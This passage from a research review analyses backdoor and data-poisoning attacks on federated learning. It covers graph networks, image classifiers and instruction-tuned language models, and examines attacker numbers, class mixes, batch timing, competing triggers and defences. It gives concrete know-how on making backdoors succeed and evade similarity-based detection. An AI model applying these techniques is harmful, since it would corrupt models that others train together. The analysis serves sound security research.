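The difference can be large. If one attacker has an ASR of 90% and four normal clients have the reported 24.52%, the average across all five is about 38%. If all five clients were attackers with an ASR of 85%, the benchmark's main measure would fall by 5 points, even though average success across the federation had more than doubled.

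It is also unclear which model these rates describe. The benchmark's formulas give each client its own weights, so the predictions may come from a client's model after local training instead of from the shared model. The size of the gap in node tasks also suggests this. Most attacks there had an ASR above 90%, and a single shared model should respond to a trigger about equally on any client's data when the data are IID. A transferred rate of 24.52% is easier to explain if the attacker's copy had just trained on the trigger and the normal clients' copies had just trained without it. If so, the ASR mainly measures how well an attacker can backdoor its own copy, and the TASR better indicates how much of the backdoor survives averaging.

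### Possible reasons for the declines

In the earlier illustration of push and push-back, the backdoor grows stronger with every extra attacker, so if adding attackers did weaken a backdoor, the cause would have to be something else.

The attackers may interfere with one another, since each trains toward its own trigger. The runs with five attackers have no honest clients, so honest clients could not explain a drop in success from four attackers to five. Interference would not be the only remaining explanation, though, and the benchmark has no runs for comparison in which all attackers deliberately share a trigger.

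A small network might also lack the capacity to learn several triggers in addition to its ordinary task. This explanation fits the main text's results poorly, because with more attackers, attack success on GraphSAGE falls in node tasks but rises in graph tasks, while GCN shows the reverse. Xu and colleagues had also attributed spare capacity to GraphSAGE. A capacity limit could still depend on the task. Widening one network while keeping the attackers the same would test this, but network width is not among the benchmark's eight factors.

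In node tasks, most attacks already exceeded 90% success with one attacker and a three-node trigger, so success had little room to rise. The rates were probably this high because a node's predicted class depends on its immediate surroundings, which even a small trigger can dominate. In graph classification, the readout step mixes the trigger with the rest of the graph, and no attack in the benchmark's main comparison exceeded 82.24%.

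Other results in node tasks also suggest that attack success was already near its maximum. The main text reports that success fell slightly as each attacker poisoned more of its data, and that it fell with larger triggers for GAT and GraphSAGE. It would be odd for both changes to weaken a backdoor, but near the maximum, small random differences can produce a slight downward trend whatever the experimenter varies. In the appendix, success rises with the poisoning rate on most datasets, which again contradicts the main text.

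Noise could plausibly explain much of the rest. Each configuration had five repetitions. With one attacker, the ASR in each repetition comes from a single client's data, so every trend starts from its least reliable point. The main text reports a rising trend in four of the six combinations of task and network and a falling trend in the other two. If the number of attackers had no effect and each trend were equally likely to rise or fall, at least four of the six would rise about a third of the time.

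The benchmark can separate the effect of the network from that of the task because it tests every network on both tasks. If its trends are real, neither GCN nor GraphSAGE always responds to extra attackers in the same way. The benchmark cannot separate the effect of interference from that of limited capacity, and it has too few clients and repetitions to rule out chance.

### Later tests with more clients

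*FedLSG* (2026), a paper on defending federated graph learning, tested the same attacker shares as the benchmark with ten times as many clients. Of its 50 clients, 10 to 50 were malicious. The task was node classification on PubMed, a citation network that the benchmark also includes, and on the larger Ogb-arxiv. The experiment followed the benchmark's method for dividing a graph and adapting attacks to federated learning, and the undefended network was a GCN. Attack success generally rose with the number of malicious clients, which agrees with the benchmark's main text on GCN but contradicts its appendix.

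The rise did not extend to every attack, because extra attackers cannot raise the success rate if their trigger does not work at all. *FedLSG* compares DPGBA, which generates triggers that resemble the ordinary data, with SBA, which uses simpler subgraphs. In the paper's main tests, with 12 of 20 clients malicious and no defence, DPGBA succeeded 93% of the time on PubMed and 95% on Ogb-arxiv. SBA succeeded 51% of the time on PubMed and never on Ogb-arxiv, even when the attack was made stronger. *FedLSG* attributes this to message passing and averaging, which in a very large graph dilute a few poisoned nodes until they no longer affect the answer.

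For graph classification, *Hide and Find* supports the benchmark's finding that attack success rises with the share of attackers. Liu and colleagues tested GTA, a trigger generator also used in the benchmark. Its average success across six datasets rose from 41% with 5% attackers to 61% with 10% and 84% with 20%.

NI-GDBA, the rival method in that comparison, poisons no training data and searches for misleading changes to a graph only after training has finished. On Mutagenicity, a collection of molecules, its recorded success falls from 95% with 5% attackers to 29% with 10% and 12% with 20%. Attackers weakening one another's backdoor cannot explain this decline, because they planted none and their number stayed at four.

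The 95% may also be a copying error. At the 5% share, all three of NI-GDBA's figures for Mutagenicity are identical to those for Liu and colleagues' own attack in the next column, including a clean accuracy of 74%, while the other three rival methods each have 63%. Success also fell on the DD protein dataset, but less sharply, from 71% to 59%.

Neither paper varied the number of attackers on GraphSAGE, so the decline in attack success on that model has not been tested with more clients. It is the only decline on which the benchmark's main text and appendix agree.

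### Where the trigger goes and when the attack starts

The choice of trigger affected attack success in the benchmark much more than any reported change in the number of attackers. In the main comparison for graph classification, success ranged from about 14% for GTA's generated triggers on random nodes to 82% for a small-world trigger, in which most nodes have tightly linked neighbours and a few edges serve as shortcuts. The small-world trigger replaced nodes chosen by their clustering score, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are connected to each other.

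In node tasks, placing the trigger on nodes chosen by clustering or number of connections worked clearly better than placing it at random. In graph tasks, this worked better with GCN, but random placement worked better with GAT and GraphSAGE. Triggers fitted to each graph were usually stronger in node tasks, while ready-made ones were usually stronger in graph tasks. A comparison of attacker numbers that uses only one trigger may therefore not carry over from one task to the other.

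Liu, Lai and colleagues also delayed the start of the attack by up to half of the training period. A node task normally ran for 200 rounds, so the longest delay left 100 rounds for poisoning. Attack success fell with later starts for all three networks, and the appendix reports the same on most datasets, although attacks still worked at every starting point they tried. The result fits the view that a backdoor depends on the total malicious contribution. It could also mean that a nearly finished model is harder to change, since a later start leaves fewer rounds for poisoning and also means the model is further trained when the attack begins.

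### Dividing one graph among clients

When clients hold pieces of one large graph, several clients can hold the same node. The benchmark's overlapping rate, which ranged from 10% to 50%, is the proportion of extra, shared nodes given to clients. In the main text's results, attack success rose with this rate. Liu, Lai and colleagues suggest that shared nodes and the edges between clients' pieces help carry the backdoor to normal clients.

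However, the attacker cannot edit another client's copy of a shared node, so overlap does not spread the trigger directly. It may help the attack by making the other clients' data more like the attacker's, so that what the model learns from the attacker's data applies better to theirs. The results in the appendix are less regular. Clean accuracy rose with overlap on most datasets, as expected when clients have more data, but attack success had no consistent pattern. It dipped at 20% overlap on the Computers product network and hardly changed on the CS co-author network.

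The benchmark also compares two ways of splitting the graph among clients. For IID data, it assigns nodes to clients at random. For non-IID data, it uses the Louvain method to find communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges inside them and few between them, and each client holds different communities. Clients then often have different mixes of classes, because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class.

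In node tasks, the random split left models more vulnerable than the Louvain split, according to both the main text and the appendix. The usual explanation is uneven data, but the two splits also leave clients with very different graphs. If each client keeps only the edges between its own nodes, a random split among five clients removes about four in five edges. On the Cora citation network, the average node would go from about four neighbours to fewer than one, before counting any overlap between clients. A three-node trigger would then outnumber most nodes' real neighbours and could dominate message passing. The Louvain split keeps many more edges, so real neighbours could dilute the trigger. The comparison cannot show whether the mix of classes or the loss of edges matters more.

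Graph tasks do not have this problem, because each small graph stays whole. For these tasks, the benchmark has two non-IID splits. One sends graphs of a given class to a particular client with a set probability, so clients differ in their mix of classes. The other gives clients very different amounts of data. GCN was more vulnerable with IID data, while GAT and GraphSAGE were more vulnerable with non-IID data. The 2025 version's takeaway that non-IID data are more susceptible therefore matches only the GAT and GraphSAGE results, and it contradicts the results for node tasks.

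The split by amount of data also changes how much weight a given number of attackers has in the average, because the benchmark describes federated averaging with clients weighted by data size. An attacker with half of all the data would have half the weight, and one with 2% would have 2%, although both would count as an attacker share of 20%.

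## The case that the attackers' data matters more than their number

The data that malicious clients hold may suit a backdoor well or badly. Zawad and colleagues argued in 2021 that when data are unevenly distributed across clients, the mix of classes the attackers hold affects success more than the number of attackers or the number of examples they poison. Their paper treats uneven data as a protection against backdoors in its first half and mainly as a danger in its second.

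### Three datasets and an index of unevenness

The experiments covered two image tasks and one text task:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 49,644 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | Positive or negative tweets, 2 classes | 6,553 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 50,000 | 200 | 20 | 500 |

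To control how uneven the data were, Zawad and colleagues limited the number of classes each client could hold. They converted that limit, $c$, into a Heterogeneity Index between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{HI}(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1}$$

$C_{\max}$ is the number of classes in the dataset. If each client can hold 4 of 10 classes, the index is $1 - 3/9$, or about 0.67. It is 0 when clients can hold every class and 1 when each client holds only one.

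The index is a coarse measure that ignores how evenly a client's examples are spread over its classes. On Sent140, which has two classes, it can only be 0 or 1. The main trends also appeared with other ways of dividing the data, including a Dirichlet split.

The attackers used Xie and colleagues' distributed attack and did not scale up their updates. In the first experiments, half of the clients in each round were malicious, and each put the trigger on half of its examples. If clients held similar amounts of data, about a quarter of the examples in a round carried the trigger.

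### Lower and less predictable success

Zawad and colleagues ran the attack ten times at each level of the index, giving the attackers different data each time. As the index rose, median attack success fell and the results varied more. They attribute this to overfitting. A client with few classes learns the features of those classes too strongly, and these features can outweigh the trigger.

In that experiment, raising the index changed the honest clients' data as well as the attackers'. A second experiment changed only the attackers' data. It kept the index fixed (0.2 for FEMNIST, 0 for Sent140 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10) and gave the attackers 25 different class mixes. Average success over 20 rounds of attack still varied widely, so the attackers' data mattered.

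The attackers' data could also explain both trends in the first experiment. When every client holds a single class, ten randomly chosen attackers on CIFAR-10 have, on average, only six or seven of the ten classes between them, and the missing classes differ from one random choice to another. As the index rises, the attackers' mix of classes therefore tends to move further from the overall mix and to vary more between runs.

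### More attackers with the same amount of poison

The next experiment challenges the view that more attackers make a stronger backdoor. Zawad and colleagues varied the number of attackers, the total number of poisoned examples (the attack budget) and the attackers' data, and plotted attack success as heat maps. When they added attackers, they divided the same budget evenly among all of them. With a budget of 1,000 examples, for instance, ten attackers would poison 100 each and twenty would poison 50 each.

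The heat maps showed no clear pattern on any of the three datasets. Two other attack methods gave the same result on the two image datasets. The paper concludes that the attackers' class mix was the dominant factor.

The two axes of the heat maps test different things. Adding attackers without adding poison should make little difference under plain averaging, because each attacker's update then has a weaker effect on the model. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, larger groups of attackers also poisoned more data, so the heat maps do not contradict those results on this point.

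The lack of a pattern as the budget changes is more surprising, because a larger budget means more poisoned data in total, and most other experiments suggest that more poisoned data should strengthen the backdoor.

### Distance from the overall class mix

To find out which class mixes worked, Zawad and colleagues measured how far the attackers' mix was from the mix in the whole training set. They used the chi-squared distance:

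$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

$E_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the whole training set, and $O_i$ is its frequency in the attackers' data. Suppose there are four equally common classes, so each $E_i$ is 0.25, and the attackers' mix is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first class contributes $0.45^2/0.25 = 0.81$, and each of the others contributes $0.15^2/0.25 = 0.09$. The distance is $0.81 + 3 \times 0.09 = 1.08$, whereas it would be 0 if the attackers' mix matched the whole training set.

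Attack success tended to fall as the distance between the two distributions grew, and results were more consistent at short distances. Other standard measures of this difference also worked.

A second set of heat maps plotted this distance against the budget and, separately, against the number of attackers. These maps showed a clearer pattern than the first set. Attackers whose data mix was close to the overall mix generally did better, and could beat attackers with a larger budget but a less representative mix.

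### Why uneven data stopped looking like a protection

The first experiments, which tested attackers who did not try to adapt, suggested that uneven data made backdoors weaker and harder to plan. An attacker who knows that the class mix matters can choose data that resembles the overall mix. Zawad and colleagues found two further ways uneven data could help an attacker.

One experiment tested how the order in which a malicious client trains on its data affects the attack. A client trains on small groups of examples, called batches, one after another, and the usual method spreads poisoned examples evenly over all of them. The experiment compared this with poisoning only the first, middle or last five of ten batches, while keeping the total number of poisoned examples the same. On FEMNIST, poisoning the last five worked best.

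A malicious client's clean batches likely weaken the backdoor much as honest clients do. If the poisoned batches come last, no clean batches follow them before the client sends its update. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well as poisoning the last five, with 80% fewer poisoned examples. In one such test, poisoned examples made up 0.2% of all training data.

This timing mattered most when data were very uneven. As the Heterogeneity Index rose, success fell more for attackers who spread their poisoned examples evenly than for those who saved them for the last batch. The result also makes the heat maps harder to interpret, because the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of an attack's strength if a fifth as many can be just as effective.

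Uneven data can also make attackers harder to detect. Some defences look for clients whose updates differ from the rest, often using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Zawad and colleagues compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. As data became more uneven, honest clients' models became less similar to the shared model, sometimes even less similar than the attackers' models. A rule that removed the least similar clients could then remove honest ones and keep attackers. Zawad and colleagues measured only this overlap, not how often an actual defence would make that mistake.

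For these reasons, Zawad and colleagues conclude in their abstract that uneven data is "more of a curse than a redemption".

### Three defences and their costs

The first proposed defence treats every client as a possible attacker. The server keeps a small IID dataset and trains each client's model on it before averaging. When this dataset was a tenth the size of the whole training set, attack success fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST and from 100% to 36% on Sent140.

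The server in federated learning is supposed to have no training data, so a tenth of the training set is a lot to require. On CIFAR-10, that is about 5,000 images, while the average client has 250. With 20 clients per round, running each client's model once over the server's dataset would process 100,000 images, twenty times as many as the clients process themselves. The server would also need to see each client's model separately, which is impossible under secure aggregation, a privacy method that reveals only the combined update.

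The second defence makes clients wait before they can take part again, so that the shared model has time to forget the backdoor. The table gives attack success for three minimum waits:

| Dataset | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 87% | 16% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 23% | 11% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

These results are hard to interpret because the stated number of clients is too small for the longer waits. On CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and 20 per round, every client has had a turn after ten rounds. A 20-round wait would allow only 10 clients per round on average, and a 50-round wait only 4. FEMNIST also runs out of clients after about ten rounds. Attack success falls sharply just where the clients run out, so some of the fall may reflect smaller rounds or another change in the set-up. Waiting does not by itself reduce the attackers' average share,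 and it requires the server to have many more clients or train with fewer at a time.

The third defence misleads attackers about the overall class mix, so that they build their poisoned data to match the wrong one. Attack success fell as the false mix moved further from the true one:

| Dataset | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.7 | Distance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 91% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
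| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

This is also the paper's best evidence that the class mix affects success, because the experimenters changed the mix deliberately instead of looking for a correlation among random draws. The size of the effect is less certain, because the main text gives an average success rate of 46% at a distance of about 0.8, while the figures in the table average 22% at 0.7 and 17% at 0.9.

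Hiding the true data mix may also be difficult. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, showed that a client could estimate it fairly accurately from changes in the shared model. Adding noise to the honest clients' updates made the estimate less accurate but did not prevent it.

### Noise in the heat maps

A heat map without a pattern could mean that the number of attackers and the budget have little effect, or that differences in the attackers' data hid the effects of both.

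As a hypothetical example, suppose that doubling the budget raises average success by 10 percentage points, and that success varies between random draws of the attackers' data, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each square of the heat map came from one draw, the larger budget would appear less successful in about 36% of comparisons. If each square averaged the results of 25 draws, this would fall to about 4%. The single-draw map would look disorderly even though a larger budget always helped on average.

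The second set of heat maps took the attackers' class mix into account and was more orderly, which fits this explanation. But each map paired the class mix with only one other factor. Zawad and colleagues did not repeat the original comparison of attacker numbers and budgets with the class mix held constant, which would have been the most direct test.

The high attacker share is another limitation. The experiment with 25 class mixes and the plot of success against chi-squared distance both followed the first experiment, in which half of the clients in each round were malicious. That share is three times the break-even point in the earlier illustration of push and push-back. With so many attackers, the backdoor may get enough support whatever their exact number, leaving their data as the main source of variation. Adding one attacker could matter much more when there are only a few.

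The evidence therefore supports the claim that the attackers' data can make a large difference to attack success. It gives much weaker support to the claim that their data generally matters more than their number, because that depends on how widely each one varies. For example, the number of attackers would look unimportant in a comparison of 40% and 50% attackers, but probably not in a comparison of 1% and 50%.

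### Later tests of the attackers' data

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*, used the same Heterogeneity Index with a smaller attacker share. Ten of their 100 clients were malicious, and they selected ten clients per round, including at least one attacker. Two existing attacks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST, again became less successful as the index rose. The decline therefore doesn't require half of the clients to be malicious.

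Mei and colleagues then gave the attackers artificial images of the classes they lacked. Attack success stayed fairly stable as the index rose, and at the most uneven settings it was 20 to 60 percentage points higher than without the images. They suggest that a trigger works mainly on the classes that attackers used to train it. For example, an attacker with no pictures of dogs can teach the model to misclassify pictures of cats that contain the trigger, but the same trigger may fail on pictures of dogs.

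Some of the gain in this comparison could have come from extra malicious updates. To improve the artificial images, the attackers also trained on some of them with false labels in earlier rounds and sent the resulting updates to the server.

If missing classes are the main problem, chi-squared distance is an imperfect predictor of attack success. With four equally common classes, attackers who hold only three of them, in equal amounts, have a distance of 1/3. Attackers with half of their data in one class and a sixth in each of the others have the same distance, but only this second group can train the trigger on every class.

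The attackers' data can also affect how much honest clients' updates weaken the backdoor. In Liu, Hu and Shu's experiments on MNIST, clients under the attacker's control first trained on clean data that matched the overall class mix. This helped the shared model converge faster, which should make honest updates smaller and less likely to dilute the backdoor. A single malicious client then sent one scaled-up update.

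With balanced classes and mildly uneven clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), the preparation made little difference because attacks in round 11 already averaged 96% success over the next ten rounds without it. With strongly uneven clients (a parameter of 0.1), average success rose from 53% to 74% when 5% of clients helped prepare the model, and to 81% when 20% did. For attacks in round 21, success rose from 68% to 79% with 5% of clients helping, but only to 77% with 20%. Matching the data seems to have mattered more than adding helpers for these later attacks, although the results varied too much between runs to be sure.

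*BAGEL* (2023) kept the number of attackers fixed and varied the source of their data. It studied federated contrastive learning, in which clients train a shared image encoder on unlabelled pictures and someone later builds a classifier on top of it. Three of the ten clients in each round were attackers. The honest clients trained on CIFAR-10, and the attackers used one of three other image collections. When all three attackers had the same targets, their attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded 47% of the time with a collection of animal pictures, 52% with STL10 and 92% with ImageNet32.

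The 45-point range shows how much the attackers' data can matter when their number stays the same. *BAGEL* suggests that ImageNet32 was more likely to contain images like those of the honest clients. But ImageNet32 also has about 1.28 million training images, compared with about 20,000 in the animal collection. The choice of collection mattered much less for classifiers of house numbers and traffic signs, where attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time with all three.

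Similarity among the attackers could also explain part of these effects. If each attacker's data matches the overall class mix, the attackers' data is also similar to one another's, so their updates may point in similar directions. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that as malicious clients' data became more diverse, the directions of their updates spread apart and a standard data-poisoning attack became less effective.

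No later study appears to have repeated the fixed-budget heat maps. The nearest comparisons vary the number of malicious clients and the amount of poison per client without keeping the total constant. Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Federated Learning* (2025), found that the number of malicious clients mattered more than the amount of poison per client, even when the data was unevenly distributed. But they studied false labels meant to reduce overall accuracy, not backdoors.

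For backdoors, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* made a similar comparison with language models in 2026. When the share of clients with poisoned data rose from 10% to 40% and the poisoning rate stayed at 10%, attack success rose from under 1% to over 60%. With more of these clients, a lower poisoning rate was enough to reach 60% success. Client data were IID, so differences in class mix could not hide the effect of either factor. But if the 10% rate applied to each affected client, the total amount of poison quadrupled along with the number of affected clients, so the effect of their number alone remains unknown.

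## Whether attackers help or hinder one another

In the earlier illustration of push and push-back, every attacker moved the shared model toward the same backdoor. That fits attackers who share one trigger and one target class. It also roughly fits attackers who each train on part of one trigger, as in Xu and colleagues' graph experiments, because the parts all lead to the same target.

Malicious clients can also have different aims. One adversary may control several clients and give each its own trigger and target class. Separate attackers may also act without knowing about one another. For example, companies that jointly train a recommendation model might each try to promote their own products. In both situations, one model has to learn several backdoors, each with its own success rate.

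### When a rival does more harm than an honest client

Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part in every round. Each attacker adds 1 to its own backdoor and takes 0.5 from each rival's, and each honest client pushes every backdoor back by 0.05. (These numbers are again invented.) A lone attacker's backdoor then changes by $(1 - 9 \times 0.05)/10 = +0.055$ per round. With two attackers, each backdoor changes by $(1 - 0.5 - 8 \times 0.05)/10 = +0.010$, and with three by $(1 - 2 \times 0.5 - 7 \times 0.05)/10 = -0.035$. Three rivals all fail where one attacker would have succeeded. If they shared a backdoor instead, each newcomer would strengthen it:

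| Attackers | Change in one shared backdoor | Change in each rival backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.055 | +0.055 |
| 2 | +0.160 | +0.010 |
| 3 | +0.265 | -0.035 |

Each new attacker replaces an honest client, so it harms the existing attackers only if it weakens their backdoors more than that client did. A new attacker that lowered their success by less than 0.05 would help them slightly. Attackers with unrelated aims could therefore help one another without knowing it.

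### Eight attackers with eight targets

*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested one to eight independent attackers on four image datasets. Each attacker had its own target class and trigger, a 24-pixel block in the top left corner of the image. The triggers differed only in shape, from a horizontal line to a vertical one. Client data were non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and the attacks began after the model had converged.

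In each round, the server combined updates from ten of the 100 clients. The attackers took part in every round, so eight attackers made up 8% of all clients but sent eight of the ten updates. They did not scale their updates. The table gives the attackers' average success rate, in per cent, and the first attacker's own rate on CIFAR-10.

| Attackers | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, first attacker only |
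|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.38 | 96.82 | 93.55 | 61.33 | 61.33 |
| 2 | 84.38 | 90.00 | 87.79 | 64.84 | 45.36 |
| 3 | 83.91 | 91.06 | 32.11 | 63.81 | 31.97 |
| 4 | 81.49 | 79.82 | 20.42 | 71.50 | 41.00 |
| 5 | 87.75 | 87.96 | 14.64 | 77.69 | 48.38 |
| 6 | 90.04 | 88.37 | 5.43 | 79.67 | 48.69 |
| 7 | 90.45 | 88.07 | 0.10 | 80.01 | 46.60 |
| 8 | 84.78 | 84.75 | 0.02 | 76.75 | 55.87 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, adding a second attacker lowered average success from 97.38% to 84.38%. With seven attackers, it was higher again, at 90.45%.

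On CIFAR-10, the first attacker's success rate fell to 31.97% when two others joined, and it never returned to its starting level. Average success still rose from 61.33% to about 80% because the newcomers' triggers worked better than the first attacker's, so the rise is not evidence that attackers help one another.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the eight triggers one at a time, which allows a fairer comparison. Average success was lower on every dataset when all eight attackers were active together. It fell from 99.38% to 84.78% on Fashion-MNIST, from 97.18% to 84.75% on MNIST, from 85.86% to 76.75% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.29% to 0.02% on Tiny-ImageNet.

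Outside Tiny-ImageNet, much of the drop in attack success came from the eighth attacker, whose trigger was the tall line. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 27.19%, while the other seven averaged 84%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this shape is hard for a model to detect. But every trigger reached at least 74% on CIFAR-10 when used alone, so the shape may have mattered only when the trigger competed with others.

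Small differences on CIFAR-10 are unreliable, because the first trigger alone scored at least 74% in one experiment and 61.33% in the other.

The collapse on Tiny-ImageNet is too large to be chance. With three attackers, the first still succeeded 89.91% of the time, but the other two succeeded less than 5% of the time. With seven, every backdoor's success rate was below 1%. Nguyen and colleagues think a small model with many classes may be unable to learn several backdoors on top of its ordinary task. Model size cannot be the whole reason, because they used the same type of network for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy also fell, from 51.54% with one attacker to 38.32% with eight, so the attackers were damaging the model's ordinary performance as well as one another's backdoors.

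### Several attackers and one dataset

Attackers can get in one another's way even when there are no updates to average. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, had attackers contribute images to a single dataset, on which one party then trained one model. This is not federated learning, but it shows how well a model learns several backdoors at once. The attackers together supplied 60% of the data in equal parts, and each put its own random pattern on 20% of its images. Average success fell steeply as their number grew:

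| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 45.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 45.4% | 22.3% | 12.7% | 9.3% |

Poisoned data always made up 12% of the dataset, so each attacker's share shrank from 12% with one attacker to 6% with two and 0.12% with 100. Some of the fall in attack success must come from these smaller shares. Testing a lone attacker who poisoned 6% of the dataset would have shown how much.

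A second experiment kept the doses equal and changed only the targets. Two attackers on MNIST succeeded 45.0% and 53.3% of the time when they had the same target class, but only 26.7% and 33.3% when their targets differed. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, average success fell from 48% with a shared target to 20% with different ones. Different targets thus seem to reduce success even at equal doses. The size of the effect is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper four attackers with a shared target on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 12% to 14% of the time at the same nominal settings.

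An attacker's strength relative to its rivals also mattered. When one of five attackers doubled its poisoning rate from 20% to 40%, its success rate on MNIST rose from 13% to 98%. When all five raised their poisoning rates to 90%, none had a success rate above 4%. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction. However, the setting for the poisoning rate also controlled how much of the image a trigger covered, so attackers with higher rates also used much larger triggers.

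### When a new backdoor displaces an old one

A single adversary can run into the same problem with its own clients. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) gave three malicious clients different triggers and targets and had them attack in different rounds with scaled-up updates. On a traffic-sign dataset, the success rate of an earlier backdoor often dropped sharply once the model learned a new one. In further tests on three datasets, one backdoor ended with a success rate near 100% each time, and the other two ended at 7% or less. However, a displaced backdoor could partly recover. One on CIFAR-10 rose from 4% to 39% over the next 30 rounds.

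To find out why, they compared the directions of the three malicious updates in the model's last layer. The pairwise cosine similarities were between -0.04 and -0.17, where -1 means exactly opposite, so the updates opposed one another only weakly. The scaling may have contributed more to the interference, because an update large enough to replace most of the shared model also replaces any backdoors earlier attackers had put there.

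To solve this, they had each malicious client also train on a few examples of the other clients' backdoors, without increasing the total amount of poisoned data. The clients' updates then pointed in similar directions, in effect forming one attack with three triggers, and all three backdoors succeeded more than 91% of the time.

Average attack success was around 90% or higher with up to nine malicious clients and about 80% with 12 or 15. With 18, it collapsed, and the model became almost useless for its ordinary task. Each added malicious client also added a backdoor, so the cause could be the number of backdoors or the volume of malicious updates.

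Attack success depended heavily on how similar the triggers were. The three backdoors averaged a 96% success rate when their targets overlapped but their triggers were distinct. When the triggers were nearly the same but the targets differed, one backdoor succeeded 95% of the time and the other two never did.

A simple limit explains the second result. If a model cannot distinguish the attackers' triggers, it gives the same output for all of them, so when the attackers have different targets, at most one can succeed on any given input. The success rates of $n$ such attackers therefore add up to at most roughly 100%, and their average is at most about $100/n$ per cent. For three attackers that is 33%, and the measured average was 31.8%.

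### Uncoordinated attackers who do not conflict

The same ceiling appears in *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which studied attackers who are unaware of one another. The server drew ten of 100 clients at random each round, so each attacker took part about ten times during a 100-round attack. When three attackers used the simplest existing method, their average success rate was 32% to 33% on all three datasets. The best attacker led the worst by 88 to 98 percentage points, so one attacker accounted for nearly all the success.

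These attackers used different trigger patterns, but in the model's internal representations, images with any of the triggers formed one cluster, well away from the ordinary images of every class. The model gave the whole cluster a single label, which depended on which attacker was dominant at the time.

Li, Zhao and colleagues then designed an attack to avoid this. Each attacker adjusts its trigger until the model represents triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class. Because the model already separates its classes, backdoors with different targets also stay separate, and the attackers do not need to communicate.

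With one to five such attackers, average success stayed above 98% on CIFAR-10, its hundred-class version CIFAR-100, and traffic signs, and no individual attacker's success fell below 97%. A3FL, a 2023 attack that also adapts its trigger during training, did about as well with three attackers when the server had no defence. Whether attackers with different targets conflict therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish their triggers.

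These tests were easier on the attackers than those of Nguyen and colleagues in one respect, because they included fewer malicious updates. Even with five attackers, there was on average only one malicious update every two rounds, compared with eight in every round in Nguyen and colleagues' largest test. Nobody has shown that the method would still avoid conflict with that many malicious updates per round, or with many more than five backdoors.

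### The same poison in more clients

Attackers with a common backdoor do not have this problem, but they still have to decide how to divide the poisoned examples among themselves. Zawad and colleagues found no clear pattern when they divided a fixed number of poisoned examples among more attackers. Experiments on language models in 2026 suggest that spreading the examples more widely can help the attack a great deal.

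In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, ten clients fine-tuned a language model to answer questions. None of the clients was malicious, but they unknowingly trained on poisoned examples that an outsider had added to public or crowd-sourced data. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a meaningless string of letters.

When all ten clients had some poisoned data, the attack success rate was above 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.02 and levelled off near 95% at poisoning rates of 0.06 and higher. When only four clients had poisoned data and the poisoning rate was fixed at 0.1, the success rate was over 60%.

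If that rate applied to each affected client, the four clients' poisoned data made up 4% of all training data, twice the 2% that did better when spread over every client. If the rate instead meant the poisoned share of all the data, the conclusion would be the same, because 10% spread over all ten clients gave about 95%. The comparison combines two separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only the spread.

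There are two likely reasons why spreading poisoned examples across all clients could strengthen a backdoor. When every client has some, no client trains only on clean data and weakens the backdoor. Adding poisoned examples to a single client also has diminishing returns. Once that client's copy of the model has learned the trigger, more examples barely change it, but they would still have an effect in a client that had none.

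### Measuring the backdoor in the average

The same paper proposes a way to measure how much of each shared update serves the backdoor. It first estimates the direction in which poisoned data pushes the model, by subtracting the average update of the unaffected clients from that of the affected ones:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

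It then splits the combined update $\Delta$ into a part $P$ along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio compares their squared lengths:

$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P \rVert^2}$$

If the combined update moves the model one unit along the backdoor direction and two units at right angles to it, the ratio is 1/4. Most of this "noise" is useful learning of the ordinary task.

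In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined over many rounds. Once a model gives the attacker's answer, it makes few errors on poisoned examples, so those examples no longer produce large updates. The ratio therefore measures how fast the model is learning the backdoor, and it can fall even while the backdoor remains strong.

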